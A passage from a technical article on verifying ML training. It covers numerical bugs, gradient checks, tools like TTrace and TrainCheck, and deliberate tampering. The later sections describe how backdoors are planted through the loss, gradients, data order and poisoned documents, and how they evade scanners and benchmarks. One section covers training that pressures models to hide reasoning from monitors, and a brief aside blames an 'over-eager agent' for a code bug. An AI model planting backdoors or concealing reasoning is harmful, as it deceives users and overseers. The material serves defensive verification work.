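To keep the exponentials from overflowing, standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all of them. If the right token has the largest logit, its exponential becomes $e^0 = 1$, and

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the right token's lead over all the others combined. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show what happens when the lead is large. Take just two tokens, with the right one ahead by 18, in 32-bit arithmetic:

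- $e^{-18}$ is about 0.000000015.
- The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so $1 + e^{-18}$ rounds to 1.
- The right token's probability is then exactly 1 and its gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. The true gradient is −0.000000015.
- The wrong token's gradient comes out correctly as +0.000000015, because 32-bit numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1.

So the gradient still pushes the wrong token down but doesn't push the right token up. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) shows that, in general, a format with $b$ significant bits loses the $e^{-m}$ once $m$ exceeds $b \ln 2$. The limit is 5.5 in bfloat16, 16.6 in 32 bits and 36.7 in 64 bits. The bfloat16 limit isn't extreme, since it corresponds to a probability of about 99.6 percent for the right token.

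An error of 0.000000015 would probably be harmless with plain gradient descent, but it can lead to a very large update with AdamW, which divides by the square root of its running average $v$. Once a network has memorized its training examples and all of them are past the limit, the gradients almost vanish and $v$ decays towards zero. Eventually a few examples fall back below the limit, their gradients reappear, and AdamW divides them by a tiny number.

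Barron and colleagues demonstrate this on small networks that learn modular arithmetic. One network, trained without weight decay, was learning to compute $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97. Around step 1,250 it reached the 32-bit limit, the loss spiked, and accuracy on unseen examples dropped from 61 to 23 percent. With corrected gradients, the same network reached 85 percent. In another task, with weight decay, the standard version averaged 94 percent and the corrected version 100 percent.

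AdamW's default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ makes the problem more likely in these experiments. With weight decay, the lead stops growing at about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. For the default this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. With $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ the lead settles at 16.1, below the limit, and the spikes don't occur. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme leads are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training, so the experiments are stronger evidence that standard code can be wrong than that the error has done much harm to existing language models.

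The repair is a line of algebra:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but evaluating the left side means subtracting 1 from a number that has already rounded to 1. The right side keeps $e^{-m}$ in the numerator, so the answer is correct even if the denominator rounds to 1. The corrected code computes the loss with a library function that is accurate for $\ln(1+x)$ when $x$ is tiny.

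A second implementation might not reveal this mistake, because it would probably use the same textbook formula. Maaz instead tests a mathematical property that any correct implementation must have. The Hypothesis tool generates up to 10,000 random lists of logits, and for each list the test checks that the gradients of each softmax output sum to zero. PyTorch's softmax failed the test in 64-bit arithmetic on the list [0, 37], just past the predicted limit of 36.7.

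His other test concerns distillation, where a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities. If student and teacher have identical logits, the gradient should be exactly zero. PyTorch's standard functions gave a small nonzero gradient because they compute the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways. Barron and colleagues had also found this error. When they started a student as an exact copy of its teacher and trained it in bfloat16, the optimizer amplified the error, and the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy.

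Maaz then ran both tests on the code that Barron and colleagues had published as the fix. The code passed the distillation test, but in the other test it produced NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation) on some inputs. It took the logarithm of the sum of the other tokens' exponentials, and the derivative of that logarithm is undefined when the sum is zero. The sum is routinely zero in attention, where the first token in a text may draw only on itself and the software sets every other score to minus infinity. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the code. Their internal version never had the bug, and they blame an "over-eager agent" that simplified the code for publication.

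### An average of averages

The second example involves gradient accumulation, not rounding. If a batch doesn't fit in a chip's memory, the trainer splits it into smaller batches, computes a gradient for each, adds up the gradients and updates the weights once. This should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2.

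- Average of the two averages: (4 + 2) / 2 = 3
- Total loss over total tokens: (10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

The specification calls for the second loss. The first also distorts the gradient, because it gives each token in the small batch a weight of 1/20 instead of 1/100, and each token in the large batch a weight of 1/180. A token in the small batch therefore counts nine times as much as one in the large batch.

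Many training programs computed the first version until October 2024. *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes the mistake in the widely used Transformers library, which Hugging Face maintains. Each model in the library had a default loss function that returned the average over the batch it received. The training program called this function once per small batch and had no way to weight the results by token count. The fix makes the function add up the losses and divide by the total number of tokens across all the small batches. Hugging Face shipped a fix within 24 hours of learning about the report, but the mistake had been in the library "for some time".

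People had noticed the discrepancy earlier and blamed rounding. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software and brought the problem to Hugging Face, notes that researchers had tried accumulating in 32 bits and still saw the discrepancy. Unsloth also found a small rounding error. A tolerance that allows too much for such errors can hide a real bug.

The error also depends on the data. In OPEN-1B's training, every sequence had 4,096 tokens and every small batch had the same number of sequences, so an average of averages was correct. It can be wrong when fine-tuning on conversations of different lengths, so code that passes a test on equal-length sequences can fail on a customer's data.

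Training with gradient accumulation switched on gave a different loss from training with it switched off, which exposed the mistake because the two should agree. A replay with the original setting would have matched the original run and missed the mistake.

### Checking a gradient with two forward passes

For gradients there is a more general reference, which is the loss itself: one can change a weight slightly and measure how much the loss changes. The usual formula is the central difference:

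$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{L(w+h) - L(w-h)}{2h}$$

Take the toy loss $L(w) = w^3$ at $w = 2$. Its exact derivative is $3w^2 = 12$. With $h = 0.1$ the formula gives

$$\frac{2.1^3 - 1.9^3}{0.2} = \frac{9.261 - 6.859}{0.2} = 12.01$$

If a programmer had mistakenly written $2w^2$ in the backward pass, the code would return 8 instead of 12 and the check would fail. A one-sided difference, $(2.1^3 - 2^3)/0.1$, gives 12.61. People prefer the central difference because it is more accurate.

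A smaller $h$ makes the formula more accurate, up to a point. The error shrinks with $h^2$, so $h = 0.01$ gives 12.0001. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and their rounding errors matter more as $h$ shrinks. In 32-bit arithmetic, $h = 0.000001$ gives 11.44, mainly because 2.000001 isn't a 32-bit number, and the nearest one, about 2.00000095, makes the actual step 5 percent too short. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same $h$ gives 12 to about nine digits.

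PyTorch's tool for this is gradcheck. *torch.autograd.gradcheck* lists a default $h$ of 0.000001 and default tolerances of 0.00001 absolute and 0.1 percent relative. These defaults assume 64-bit numbers. In the forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a correct layer failed the check because the numbers were 32-bit. One reply recommends converting everything to 64 bits or raising $h$ to between 0.0001 and 0.001.

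Two common parts of neural networks cause false alarms. One is any function with a kink, such as ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. At exactly 0, the central difference gives 0.5, the average of the slopes on either side, while the code usually returns 0. The two results also differ at any other input closer to the kink than $h$. A tester can make $h$ smaller or move the input away from the kink.

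The other is dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. If the two forward passes draw different random numbers, their losses might be 2.31 and 2.29 for reasons unrelated to the weight. Dividing that difference by 0.000002 gives a false gradient of 10,000. The tester must use the same random numbers for both passes or turn dropout off, though turning it off leaves the dropout code untested. Gradcheck also checks for randomness, but PyTorch's *Allow nondet_tol for nondeterminism in gradcheck and gradgradcheck*, a note on a change to the tool, points out that it tries only twice, so occasional randomness can make a test pass on one run and fail on another.

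### Every weight, or one random direction

By default, gradcheck changes one input number at a time, with two forward passes for each. That is fine for a single layer of small size but hopeless for a whole language model. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes a fast mode that changes all of the inputs at once, along a random direction $u$ of length 1. For a loss, which is a single number, the comparison becomes

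$$g \cdot u \;\approx\; \frac{L(\theta + hu) - L(\theta - hu)}{2h}$$

The left side multiplies each entry of the code's gradient $g$ by the corresponding entry of $u$ and adds up the products. (For functions with several outputs, fast mode also combines the outputs with a second random vector $v$. Random vectors can test matrix products in a similar way.)

The table compares the compute needed for the model in the example run, using a small batch of 1,000 tokens and assuming 300 weight matrices. It counts only forward passes, because the code's own gradient takes a single backward pass in every case.

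| What the check changes | Forward passes | Operations | One H100 at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight in turn | 20 billion | 4 × 10²³ | 32 years |
| Each weight matrix in turn, along one random direction | 600 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 30 seconds |
| All weights together, along one random direction | 2 | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.1 seconds |

Checking each weight would take 67 times as much computing as the whole training run. In 64-bit arithmetic, all three would be slower.

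A gradient check along a single direction can miss errors that cancel along it. Suppose the true gradients of two weights are 0.3 and 0.1 and the code swaps them. If the check increases both weights by the same amount, the true and swapped gradients both give a predicted loss change of 0.4 per unit, and the check passes. If it increases the first weight and decreases the second, the true gradients give +0.2 and the swapped ones give −0.2, so the check fails. Exact cancellation is very unlikely with random directions, and checking a second direction makes it even less likely.

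The bigger problem is that the slope shrinks as the number of weights grows. Along a random direction of length 1 through 10 billion weights, a gradient of length 1 typically produces a slope of only $1/\sqrt{10^{10}} = 0.00001$, which equals gradcheck's default absolute tolerance for a single entry. A tester who applied that tolerance unchanged would usually pass code that returned zeros for the entire gradient. Judging the difference relative to the expected slope solves this, but a mistake in one weight out of 10 billion would still go unnoticed. Testing one matrix at a time is a reasonable compromise, and it also shows which matrix contains the mistake. PyTorch similarly suggests running gradcheck's fast mode first, then the slow mode for details if the fast one fails.

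Of the mistakes described so far, gradient checking would almost certainly have caught the zero gradients in Gensyn's earlier run. It would have missed the accumulation error, because the code correctly computed the gradient of the wrong loss. It would also have missed the softmax error at a lead of 18. In 64 bits the error doesn't occur at that lead, and in 32 bits the difference of 0.000000015 is far below the default tolerance.

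Gradient checks therefore work best alongside other quick tests. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) runs up to 18 such tests in one call on one batch, including checks that every weight changes after an optimizer step and that one example's output does not depend on the other examples in the batch. The median run takes a second. On 191 models from families not used to develop the tool, it detected 78 percent of deliberately inserted bugs, compared with 48 percent for a tool that monitors training. It also found a real bug in a published image model, whose predictions depended on the other images in the batch.

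Its record on real bugs is much weaker. Gwardys judged that such a test could catch only 3 of 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow and 3 of 18 silent errors from another research collection. The 78 percent mostly reflects the kinds of bugs he chose to insert.

### Comparing one step with a trusted run

Many of the real errors arise only when software splits a model across several chips. If two chips each hold half of a layer, the program must add their partial results at the right moment and exactly once. Wen and colleagues found a case where eight chips summed a gradient they had already summed, so some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient. AdamW would mostly cancel a constant factor of eight because it divides the gradient by its own typical size, which makes such a mistake even harder to notice in the loss.

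TTrace is a testing system for this situation. It runs one training step on a single chip with an implementation that the developers trust, runs the same step on the divided version, and compares the numbers inside:

1. It gives both versions identical weights and inputs.
2. It records the output of each part of the network, the gradients, and the weights after the optimizer update.
3. It joins the pieces from different chips into full tensors. If two chips should hold the same piece but don't, that already indicates a bug.
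4. It compares each full tensor with the one from the single chip.
5. To locate a bug, it can overwrite the input of each part with the same values in both versions, so that errors from earlier layers don't carry over.

The two versions add numbers in different orders, so their results never match exactly, and TTrace needs a threshold. To set it, TTrace changes the trusted version's input by about one rounding error, runs it again, and measures how much each tensor changes. This shows how large a difference to expect from rounding alone at each layer. A much larger difference in the divided version suggests a bug.

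The method relies on layers not amplifying small errors very much. TTrace's developers prove that, under certain assumptions, the relative error in the forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{Y}_L - Y_L \rVert}{\lVert Y_L \rVert} \approx O(L \cdot \varepsilon)$$

Here $Y_L$ is the exact output after $L$ layers, $\hat{Y}_L$ is the computed output, and $\varepsilon$ is the relative rounding error of the number format. The bound for gradients can grow at each layer by a constant factor close to 1. In tests with up to 128 layers, rounding differences stayed near $\varepsilon$, while two bugs that the developers examined closely caused differences of about 100 times $\varepsilon$.

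TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers reproduced from Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large models, and from a companion library. It also found three new bugs, which the chip company Nvidia confirmed. One of the known bugs used the wrong mask when looking up the first layer's weights. The loss differed by 3 percent from that of a correct run only after more than 4,000 training steps, which took 6 hours and 40 minutes. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers and then shrank as correct layers processed it, so a comparison of final outputs alone could easily have missed it.

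The reference has to be correct, though, and the single-chip version has to fit on one chip. If both versions use the same softmax, both round the same gradient to zero, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Wen and colleagues therefore compare gradients with the implementation that the model's developers released, which shares no low-level code with the framework. They accept differences of up to four times the measured noise. Across three models, the difference was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs without a known defect and at least 4.35 times in defective runs, so the margin is small. They give no verdict on models too new to have a second implementation.

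### Rules learned from healthy programs

TrainCheck, from the University of Michigan, extracts rules from training programs that work and needs no second version of the same model. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed it for errors like one from the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights.

That error was in gradient clipping. The training software divided most layers among several chips but gave each chip a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers. The optimizer clipped the gradient for these layers only on the first chip, so the copies, which should have stayed identical, received different updates and drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the error only after 10 days, while investigating something else.

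TrainCheck records which functions a healthy program calls and how its weights change, and then looks for patterns of a few types:

- two tensors always have equal values;
- one event always happens during another, such as a change of weights during an optimizer step;
- certain functions always run in a certain order;
- a function's arguments or outputs always satisfy some condition.

Most patterns hold only in certain circumstances, which TrainCheck finds by comparing cases where a pattern held with cases where it failed. From a small run on two GPUs, it inferred that weight tensors with the same name have equal values on different GPUs if the software hasn't split them. Only one pair of tensors in 39 fitted the simpler rule that weights are equal, so a method that kept only common patterns would have discarded that rule. In a reproduction of the BLOOM error, the clipping went wrong in the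 second step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one step of the cause. Methods that track the loss, accuracy and gradient size detected two in total. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs in popular libraries. When it learned its rules from five or six example programs, fewer than 2 percent of the rules raised false alarms on programs without known bugs. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2 percent, although one toy program took 1.6 times as long.

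The rules are reliable only if the example programs are correct. If every example averaged its losses wrongly, the error would look like normal behavior. Because TrainCheck saves space by storing short hashes of tensors, it can detect that two tensors differ but is little help in determining whether a loss should be 3 or 2.2. It can therefore complement a numerical reference but not replace one.

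### Rewards computed from the wrong text

Even when the loss, gradient and optimizer code is correct, the training signal may be based on the wrong text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader (often another language model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They generally try not to let graders score it, because a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn to leave things out of its reasoning.

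If a developer penalizes shortcuts and the penalty mistakenly applies to the written reasoning too, the model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Openly discussed shortcuts would drop in both cases, so the drop alone wouldn't show which one happened.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to graders. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that this had happened with some of its recent models. GPT-5.5 was not among them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that the exposure affected 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

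OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would reduce that usefulness. On the Anthropic cases, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the longer-term concern that if developers use an affected model's reasoning to start training later models, those models could inherit its habit of concealment.

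A full recomputation of any of these runs could match the original bit for bit, because the graders would receive the same text and return the same scores, and every gradient would follow correctly from those scores. To find the mistake, a verifier has to compare the grader's actual input with a rule about what that input may contain. A direct test would change only the reasoning, keep the answer and the grader's random numbers fixed, and check whether the score changes. OpenAI found its cases by building an automatic detector for exposed reasoning and running it over past training runs.

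## Deliberate tampering with loss, gradients and updates

The mistakes in the previous section were accidents. Someone who damages training on purpose can pick a change that the usual tests miss.

This apparently happened at ByteDance, which dismissed an intern in August 2024. The company confirmed interference with model training but called rumors about 8,000 affected GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). It later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The company alleges that the intern tampered with code in June and July because of a grievance about resource allocation (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance says its large models were unaffected.

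### Who could tamper

An insider is one of four kinds of people or firms with both a motive and the necessary access.

| Who | Likely motive | Controls | Usually can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired training provider | Saving compute, or planting a backdoor | Code, data order, chips and saved records | The customer's own copy of the specification and data |
| Participant in shared training | Collecting rewards without working, or sabotage | The numbers its own machines send | Other participants' machines |
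| Insider | Grievance or sabotage | Whatever code, data and checkpoints the job gives access to | Records that colleagues keep separately |
| Supplier of training code | Reaching many models at once | What the code does on every customer's machines | The customer's data and finished model |

A hired provider has the most control. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) points out that customers of cloud training services see little of the training, so a malicious provider could return a model that does well on the customer's tests but misbehaves when an input contains a secret trigger. An insider may have to deceive only a supervisor. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi et al., 2025) considers a developer who trains on one batch and reports another.

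A code supplier has less control over any one run but can affect far more runs. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) rates tampered code as the kind of backdoor attack with the widest range of victims. The trainer may be one of them, and can then hand over a tampered model despite being honest.

### A second objective in the loss

The idea of planting a backdoor through the loss goes back to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training or the resulting model. The code leaves the network and the optimizer alone and changes only the number that the loss function returns:

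$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The main loss is the ordinary one. The backdoor loss is low when the network gives the attacker's chosen answer to inputs that contain the trigger. The code makes these inputs from the customer's own batches during training. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each update moves the weights towards both objectives. The objectives conflict only on inputs with the trigger, which are rare or absent in ordinary data, so ordinary accuracy barely changes as long as the two losses' coefficients are well balanced. The code adjusts these coefficients during training.

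| Ordinary task | Trigger and hidden behavior | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Backdoor accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize objects | Nine-pixel pattern: answer "hen" | 69.1%, 69.1% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognize objects | One pixel: answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Judge film reviews | A director's name: answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |
| Count faces | One pixel: identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |

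In the film-review case, any review that mentions the director triggers the backdoor, so nobody has to tamper with an input later.

Tests of the training code would probably have missed the change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value. An attacker can also leave most steps unchanged. When the attack altered only 10 percent of batches, ordinary accuracy fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

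Their proposed defense looks for the operations that a second objective adds to the computational graph, the record of the operations that lead from the inputs to the loss. The graph grows because the network has to process the trigger inputs too. An expert inspects the correct graph once and signs it, and the training software then compares the actual graph with the signed one at every step. Occasional comparisons aren't enough, because the attack can work even if it runs in only some steps. The defense assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code.

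*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies add-ons that speed up training on particular chips. In one widely used system, such an add-on can read and change gradients after the backward pass and before the optimizer uses them, so it can tamper with training even when the loss and its graph are correct. In the paper's image-recognition tests, a single poisoned training image normally had almost no effect. When a malicious add-on kept returning the image to later batches and enlarged its gradient, the resulting backdoor worked more than 97 percent of the time.

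Signing the software doesn't help much here, because a signature shows where a package came from, not what it does to the gradients. Signing the graph of operations that actually run is also difficult because, as Rahaman and colleagues note, training systems routinely merge and rearrange operations for speed, and there is no public reference for what the resulting graph should look like.

Other attacks target the customer's data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes model code that searches for secrets in the data during fine-tuning and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger.

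Replay can expose all of these changes unless the verifier has installed the same compromised package as the trainer. A verifier who suspects the package's supplier therefore needs independently written software, which reintroduces small rounding differences.

### False gradients and edited state

A participant in shared training may have no access to the loss. For machines arranged in pipeline stages, *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a dishonest one could send instead of the correct result: constants, random numbers, old values, or correct values with noise, a different scale or flipped signs. Sending constants or old values saves the participant work. To flip signs, the participant must first compute the real gradient, so doing this only makes sense as sabotage.

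The single weight from the AdamW example in the first section shows the effects of some of these forms of tampering. It starts at 0.5, and its correct gradient is 0.028.

| Gradient sent | New weight | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.028 | 0.49949 | −0.00051 |
| Old value, say 0.010 | 0.49960 | −0.00040 |
| Zero | 0.49972 | −0.00028 |
| Flipped, −0.028 | 0.50005 | +0.00005 |

AdamW moves the weight in the right direction even when the gradient is zero, because it still has its running average of earlier gradients. Occasional skipped work can therefore look like slightly slow learning. But every false result in the table is off by more than a thousand times the spacing of 32-bit numbers near 0.5, so replaying that step would expose it.

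Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that checking random steps isn't enough in shared training, because some attacks do their damage within a few steps. This is a good argument for monitoring every message during the run, as their system does. The argument is weaker against checks after the fact, since the trainer can return to an earlier checkpoint if the verifier finds the damage. Their monitoring caught strong attacks more reliably than weak ones.

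Someone with access to the training machines can also edit the weights or the optimizer state directly. Multiplying AdamW's average of squared gradients by 10,000 for a block of weights would almost freeze those weights at first, even if the machines compute every later gradient and update correctly. As in the hardware example, the weights would take roughly 10,000 steps to recover with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but only about 200 with the 0.95 used in the table above. Rahaman and colleagues also tested an edit at the very end of training that hid the customer's training settings in tiny changes to the weights, which an accomplice could later decode.

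As with a hardware fault, the verifier can detect the edit only by replaying the interval that contains it. If the edit comes after the last checkpoint, every interval passes, so the verifier must also compare the released model with that checkpoint.

Tampering that continues during training leaves more evidence. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a compromised component that hides training data in chosen weights at the start, then blocks updates to those weights while the rest of the network trains normally. Replaying any interval with clean software would change those weights and expose the tampering.

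### Correct steps in a harmful order

Tampering doesn't require a wrong gradient or a wrong update. Take a toy model with one weight $w$, where each batch has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$. Half the batches have $a = 1$ and half have $a = -1$, so the best weight overall is 0. Each step moves the weight halfway to the current batch's $a$. Starting from 0, six steps give:

- $1, -1, 1, -1, 1, -1$: final weight −0.33
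- $1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1$: final weight −0.77
- $-1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1$: final weight +0.77

All three runs use the same data and compute every step correctly. The order matters because each gradient depends on the weights produced by the earlier steps.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) shows how to attack training by changing the order of the data. The attacker controls software between the stored data and the training program, perhaps the disk software or the code that draws random samples, and needs no access to the model. A second, smaller model trained on the same batches lets the attacker estimate well enough which examples are hard.

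On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the network normally reached 90.5 percent accuracy. Changing only the order of whole batches reduced this to about 79 percent. Regrouping the images into different batches did far more damage. The network reached its best accuracy, about 30 percent, during the first pass through the data, when the attacker was only observing, and after that it mostly performed at about chance level. Text was less vulnerable, and reordering whole batches of news articles had almost no effect.

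The attack doesn't have to last long. In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues interfered only during the tenth pass through the data, and the network was still about 3 percentage points worse at the hundredth.

They also planted backdoors using unaltered images with correct labels. The attacker works out what gradient a batch of poisoned images would produce, then looks for ordinary images whose gradient is similar. With access to the model, the best version of the attack made the trigger work 91 percent of the time, compared with over 99 percent for ordinary poisoning. Without access, the best result was 68 percent, and a less conspicuous trigger did much worse. Success also varied a lot with the chosen target. The networks were small, so the results don't show that the attack would work on a large language model.

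If the trainer presents the harmful order as the planned one, replay will confirm every step. Shumailov and colleagues therefore want developers to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. For example, the trainer could publish a commitment to the data before trainer and verifier jointly generate the seed that determines the order. A replay would then expose any other order. If the trainer picks the seed alone, it can try many and keep the one it likes, although finding a harmful order that way would be much harder than arranging one directly.

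Shared reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines a setting where participants exchange written answers instead of gradients, and each trains its own model on them. A malicious participant can steer the other models with carefully written answers, even though every honest machine computes its gradients correctly.

### How many steps an attacker needs

A spot check is much more likely to find tampering that affects many steps than tampering that affects few. The best evidence on how little tampering can be enough to change a model's behavior comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each poisoned document contained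 normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

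Souly and colleagues counted documents, not altered steps, so their result doesn't mean that 250 altered steps are necessary or always enough. The number of steps depends on how the attacker distributes the documents. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so all 250 would fill less than half of one batch in the example run. If they were scattered at random, they would land in about 250 different steps and about 220 of the 1,000 intervals.

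Putting all the poisoned examples into one step would probably not work. In further experiments with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, the backdoor needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. But four fully poisoned batches were enough to teach Pythia to switch from English to German after a trigger, whether they came early or late in a run of 143,000 batches. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned sequences, so the attacker used many more examples but far fewer steps.

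In the example run, the batches are about half as large, so the equivalent would be between four and eight steps, which would usually fit into one interval.

| Tampering in the example run | Altered steps | Altered intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Skip whole intervals to save 10% of the compute | 10,000 | 100 |
| Secretly swap in 250 poisoned documents at random | About 250 | About 220 |
| Secretly swap in a few fully poisoned batches | About 4 to 8 | 1 or 2 |
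| Edit the weights or optimizer state once | 1 | 1 |
| Declare poisoned data or a harmful order openly | 0 | 0 |

Random spot checks are well suited to catching a provider who skips work to save money, because each of the 1,000 intervals is only 0.1 percent of the cost, so the provider has to skip many of them. Spot checks are much worse at catching someone who wants to insert a backdoor, who may need to tamper with only one interval. If poisoned documents are already in the declared data, as Souly and colleagues assume, even full recomputation would not detect them.

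The small numbers are for simple behaviors, writing gibberish and switching languages, and nobody knows how the count grows for more complicated ones. Pythia's backdoor also weakened slowly during further clean training, and fine-tuning aimed directly at the unwanted behavior almost removed it. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training as inconclusive. An attacker who controls the gradients or weights directly isn't limited to what poisoned text can do, so these experiments don't establish the minimum amount of tampering such an attacker would need.

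### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence

Testing the finished model takes much less computation than replaying its training and catches crude sabotage, such as the regrouped image batches, but it can miss a backdoor. Benchmarks measure behavior on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues compared a Pythia model that had seen five poisoned batches with a clean one on eight standard benchmarks. No score differed by more than one percentage point, and some were slightly higher for the poisoned model.

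Tests designed to find backdoors are better, but an attacker who knows the test can train the model to pass it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov hid their image backdoor from a well-known scanner by adding a third term to the loss, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

Even a tester who knows the trigger could miss the backdoor. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes models that respond normally to the trigger when the tester runs them without optimization, but misbehave when the customer turns on a standard speed optimization. The optimization software is harmless and unmodified. A tester would therefore have to run the model with the same software and settings that the customer will use.

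## Spot checks: how many steps to recompute and how to choose them

Replaying every interval of the example run would take about 4,200 GPU-hours. A spot check can reduce that by replaying only a sample of intervals. The sample size needed depends on how many intervals the trainer altered and how sure the verifier wants to be of picking at least one altered interval.

### The chance of picking an altered interval

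Suppose a run has $K$ intervals, the trainer altered $m$ of them, and the verifier picks $k$ different ones at random to replay. The tampering goes unnoticed only if all $m$ altered intervals are among the $K-k$ that the verifier leaves out. For one altered interval, the probability of that is $(K-k)/K$. Given that, the probability for the next one is $(K-k-1)/(K-1)$, and so on. Multiplying these gives

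$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{K-k-i}{K-i} \;\approx\; 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)^m$$

The approximation assumes that each altered interval lands in the sample independently with probability $k/K$, which slightly understates the chance of catching the trainer. With 10 intervals, 2 of them altered, and 3 replays, the exact chance is 53 percent and the approximation gives 51 percent.

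The table lists how many of the example run's 1,000 intervals the verifier must replay for a 95 percent chance.

| Altered intervals | Possible cause | Replays, exact | Replays, approximation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One edit to the weights | 950 | 950 | 3,960 |
| 2 | A few poisoned batches across a boundary | 777 | 777 | 3,240 |
| 10 | Ten separate edits | 258 | 259 | 1,080 |
| 100 | Skipping 10% of the work | 29 | 30 | 120 |
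| 220 | 250 poisoned documents at random | 12 | 14 | 50 |

So 29 replays are enough to catch a provider who skips a tenth of the work, but they have only a 2.9 percent chance of catching a single edit. Berghoff gives a similar example with 2,500 intervals. If the attacker alters 5 of them and the verifier replays 50, the verifier misses the attack 90 percent of the time.

Shorter intervals help against some kinds of cheating. If the trainer skips 10 percent of the run, 29 replays are enough whatever the interval length, so with intervals of 10 steps the check takes 12 GPU-hours instead of 120, though the checkpoints would take up 1,200 TB. Shorter intervals don't reduce the computation for the scattered documents, because each document now affects a shorter interval and the verifier needs about 120 short replays instead of 12 long ones. To check for a single edit, the verifier must still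 replay 95 percent of the run.

All of these figures hold only if replaying an altered interval always exposes it. If a replay exposes it with probability $q$, the chance of catching the trainer falls to about $1-(1-qk/K)^m$. In schemes that allow for rounding differences, such as *OVIG*, $q$ may be less than 1 because a small enough alteration may look like rounding.

The formula also counts each altered interval as one, no matter how much the trainer altered in it. Berghoff points out that a trainer can lie about the number of steps. The trainer could declare an ordinary interval of 100 steps but run thousands, all on poisoned data, and this would still count as one altered interval.

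### Committing before the draw

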